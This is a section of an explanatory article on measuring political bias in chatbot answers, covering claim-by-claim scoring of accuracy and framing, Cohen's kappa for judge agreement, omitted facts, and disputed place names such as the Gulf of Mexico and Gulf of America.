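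The lean could also come from the training data. The people who choose which facts to include in a collection of truths may favour one side's concerns. The true statements might also share a style with left-leaning ones. Fulay and colleagues looked for political content and telltale wording in their data and thought neither was a sufficient explanation. The models may also have already learned from their original training text to associate careful, factual language with left-leaning writers, and training on truthfulness may have strengthened that association.

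Based on this finding, Phan and colleagues conclude that developers need to correct political bias after training. A correction would make the model fairer if the lean comes from its answers to value statements, but less accurate if the lean comes from its answers about climate science. Evaluators could help show which is happening by sorting the statements into factual claims and value judgments and measuring the lean separately for each.

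### Checking an answer claim by claim

An evaluator can sort the claims in a chatbot's reply in the same way. Suppose that on 1 June 2025, a user asks whether the US federal minimum wage should rise to $15 an hour, and a chatbot gives this invented answer:

> The federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour and has not risen since 2007. Thirty states require more. Past increases have raised the hourly pay of low-wage workers. A $15 minimum would cost 1.4 million jobs. Even so, nobody who works full time should live in poverty, and Congress should raise the minimum instead of denying hard-working families a raise.

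The evaluator splits the answer into claims small enough to be true or false on their own and labels each one. A *record* is something a document can confirm, such as a law or a date. An *empirical finding* is a conclusion from research about what has happened. A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen, and a *value judgment* is a claim about what is good or what someone should do. The label *choice of words* is for loaded phrases.

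Evaluators check claims about records and empirical findings against an answer key, which gives the correct answer, its source and the period for which it holds. The entry for the states needs frequent checking. For empirical findings, people with different politics should write the key together. If they cannot agree after reading the research, the question is open, and the evaluator should not count either answer as an error. For example, economists still disagree about how many jobs minimum wages eliminate, so the key could require only that an answer describe the disagreement fairly.

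Judges then rate the remaining passages from −2 (strongly favours opponents of the rise) to +2 (strongly favours supporters). Half the judges should lean left and half should lean right, and none should know which chatbot wrote the answer. The ratings below are invented averages for each group.

| Claim or phrase | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The minimum is $7.25 | Record | Correct |
| It has not risen since 2007 | Record | Wrong, since it last rose in July 2009 |
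| Thirty states require more | Record | Correct |
| Past increases raised low-wage workers' hourly pay | Empirical finding | Correct |
| A $15 minimum would cost 1.4 million jobs | Forecast | Left −2, right −1 |
| Nobody who works full time should live in poverty | Value judgment | Left 0, right +1 |
| Congress should raise the minimum | Value judgment | Left +1, right +2 |
| "denying hard-working families a raise" | Choice of words | Left +1, right +2 |

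Three of the four checkable claims are correct, so the accuracy score is 75 percent. The four passages have average ratings of −1.5, +0.5, +1.5 and +1.5, which gives an overall lean of +0.5. To put this on a scale where 100 means no lean, the evaluator can calculate 100 × (1 − 0.5/2) = 75. Slants in opposite directions partly cancel out in this score, so the evaluator should also publish the separate ratings.

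The judges don't rate checkable claims, so an accurate but politically awkward fact cannot lower the framing score. Attribution can change whether a claim is checkable. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress, estimated in 2021 that raising the minimum wage to $15 by 2025 would eliminate 1.4 million jobs. A statement that the office made this estimate can be checked against the record, while "it would eliminate 1.4 million jobs" is a forecast that leaves out the source and the uncertainty.

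Now suppose that the developer fixes one of the problems:

| Version of the answer | Accuracy | Framing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Date corrected, wording unchanged | 100 | 75 | 87.5 |
| Wording made neutral, date still wrong | 75 | 100 | 87.5 |

The average makes the two revisions look equally good, but one still contains a factual error and the other is still slanted. Published results that combine scores, such as Forum AI's 90 percent for flawed election answers, have the same problem. Phan and colleagues found that adding Anthropic's published system prompt to Claude Opus 4.7 raised its sentiment consistency from 39.3 to 50.8 percent and lowered its helpfulness consistency from 64.3 to 52.4. The average only fell from 51.8 to 51.6, although users would have received noticeably different replies.

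### When judges disagree

Two judges will agree on some passages by luck. Cohen's kappa measures how far they agree beyond that:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of passages on which they agree, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree if each handed out labels at random in their usual proportions. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0. Suppose that two judges label 100 passages:

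| | Right-leaning judge: slanted | Right-leaning judge: fair |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning judge: slanted | 15 | 15 |
| Left-leaning judge: fair | 20 | 50 |

The two judges agree on 65 of the 100 passages. The left-leaning judge calls 30 percent slanted and the right-leaning judge 35 percent, so the agreement rate expected by chance is 0.30 × 0.35 + 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.56. Kappa is therefore (0.65 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.20, which is low.

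A high rate of agreement can also be largely due to chance. If both of Anthropic's graders had passed 90 percent of the pairs, they would have agreed on 82 percent by chance. Their 92 percent agreement would then give a kappa of 0.56, and the human graders' 85 percent would give 0.17 at the same pass rate. Kappa depends on how common each label is, so evaluators should publish the full table of labels with it.

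To find out why agreement is low, an evaluator can compare judges who share the same politics. If two left-leaning judges agree on 88 of 100 passages, and each calls 30 percent slanted, their kappa is 0.71. If right-leaning judges agree with each other about as well, the judges understand the task and the two camps see the passages differently. The evaluator should then report the split rather than an average, because ratings of −2 and +2 have the same average as two ratings of 0.

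If judges with the same politics also disagree, the instructions are probably vague or the judges careless, and the framing score means little until the evaluator fixes the problem. If judges often disagree about the labels themselves, such as whether a sentence is a forecast or a finding, the labels need clearer definitions. Disagreement about a matter of record, such as what a law says, is a reason to check the source again, because the majority of judges may be wrong.

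High agreement among judges doesn't prove that a passage is fair, because they may share a blind spot. A larger and more varied panel reduces this risk. In the study on which the Post modelled its test, 10,000 Americans rated answers for slant. According to Schaul, they preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party's views.

### True statements that mislead

A claim-by-claim check doesn't cover what an answer leaves out. In the same 2021 report, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a $15 minimum wage would lift 0.9 million people out of poverty. One chatbot could cite only the estimated job losses and another only the fall in poverty. Both would score 100 percent for accuracy, but their readers would get opposite impressions of the report.

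Dragomir and colleagues found similar gaps in accounts of Romania's health system. Chatbots correctly mentioned low spending and staff shortages, but largely left out the hospital fires, the infection scandals and the patients who had to bring their own supplies. A reader would learn how the system works but not why so many Romanians distrust it. The training text may have covered these problems thinly, so their omission is not evidence that anyone intended to mislead.

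To catch omissions, the evaluator needs a checklist written before anyone reads the answers. Judges from each side could list the three facts they think a reader most needs, and the evaluator would keep those that the answer key supports. If an answer on raising the minimum wage includes all three of the opponents' facts and one of the supporters' three, the evaluator would report "3 of 3 and 1 of 3" with the framing score, without changing the accuracy score. The checklist has to suit the length of the answer, because six facts and their context won't fit into 30 words.

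A fair answer doesn't always need equal numbers of claims from each side. On whether vaccines cause autism, few claims on one side's list would match the answer key, and an answer that reflects this is not slanted. The order of claims also matters, even when none are missing. Phan and colleagues give the example of a speech that "was received well" but "included several controversial claims". Whichever part comes last tends to leave the stronger impression, so the judges need to see the whole answer as well as its parts.

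### Gulf of Mexico or Gulf of America

Evaluators can find it hard to label a name as a factual error or disputed framing, because a name may be both a legal fact and a way of taking sides. On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the interior secretary to rename the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America in the official federal database of place names. The order binds US agencies but not other countries, and Mexico rejected the new name. The Associated Press kept using the old name while acknowledging the new one, and the White House barred its reporters from some events. Google Maps began showing the new name to users in the United States, the old one to users in Mexico, and both to users elsewhere.

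| Statement in an answer | Label | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| "The US government's official name is the Gulf of America" | Record | Correct since early 2025 |
| "The US government's official name is the Gulf of Mexico" | Record | Stale since early 2025 |
| "Every country now calls it the Gulf of America" | Record | Wrong |
| "The storm crossed the Gulf of Mexico" | Choice of words | Not an error, so judges rate it |
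| "The storm crossed the Gulf of America" | Choice of words | Not an error, so judges rate it |

The order justifies changing a chatbot's answer about the official US name, but it does not by itself require the chatbot to use that name in a weather report. A developer who switches names should announce this as a change of policy. Judges may well split along party lines over either name. A reply could use one name and mention the other, though some readers would object to whichever came first.

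Alali and colleagues asked nine models whether "the Persian Gulf" is the correct name for the water between Iran and the Arabian Peninsula, and eight said yes. A yes-or-no answer leaves out that Arab governments generally call it the Arabian Gulf. *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?* describes a broader test of 1,139 claims from the database Wikidata, where the answer depends on whose authority one accepts. None of the four models tested reliably acknowledged the dispute, and step-by-step reasoning made them worse at it overall.

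An evaluator can avoid much of this confusion by asking who uses a name rather than which name is correct. "What does the US government call this body of water?" should get the same answer in Houston and in Veracruz, even if the chatbot's weather reports use different names in the two cities.
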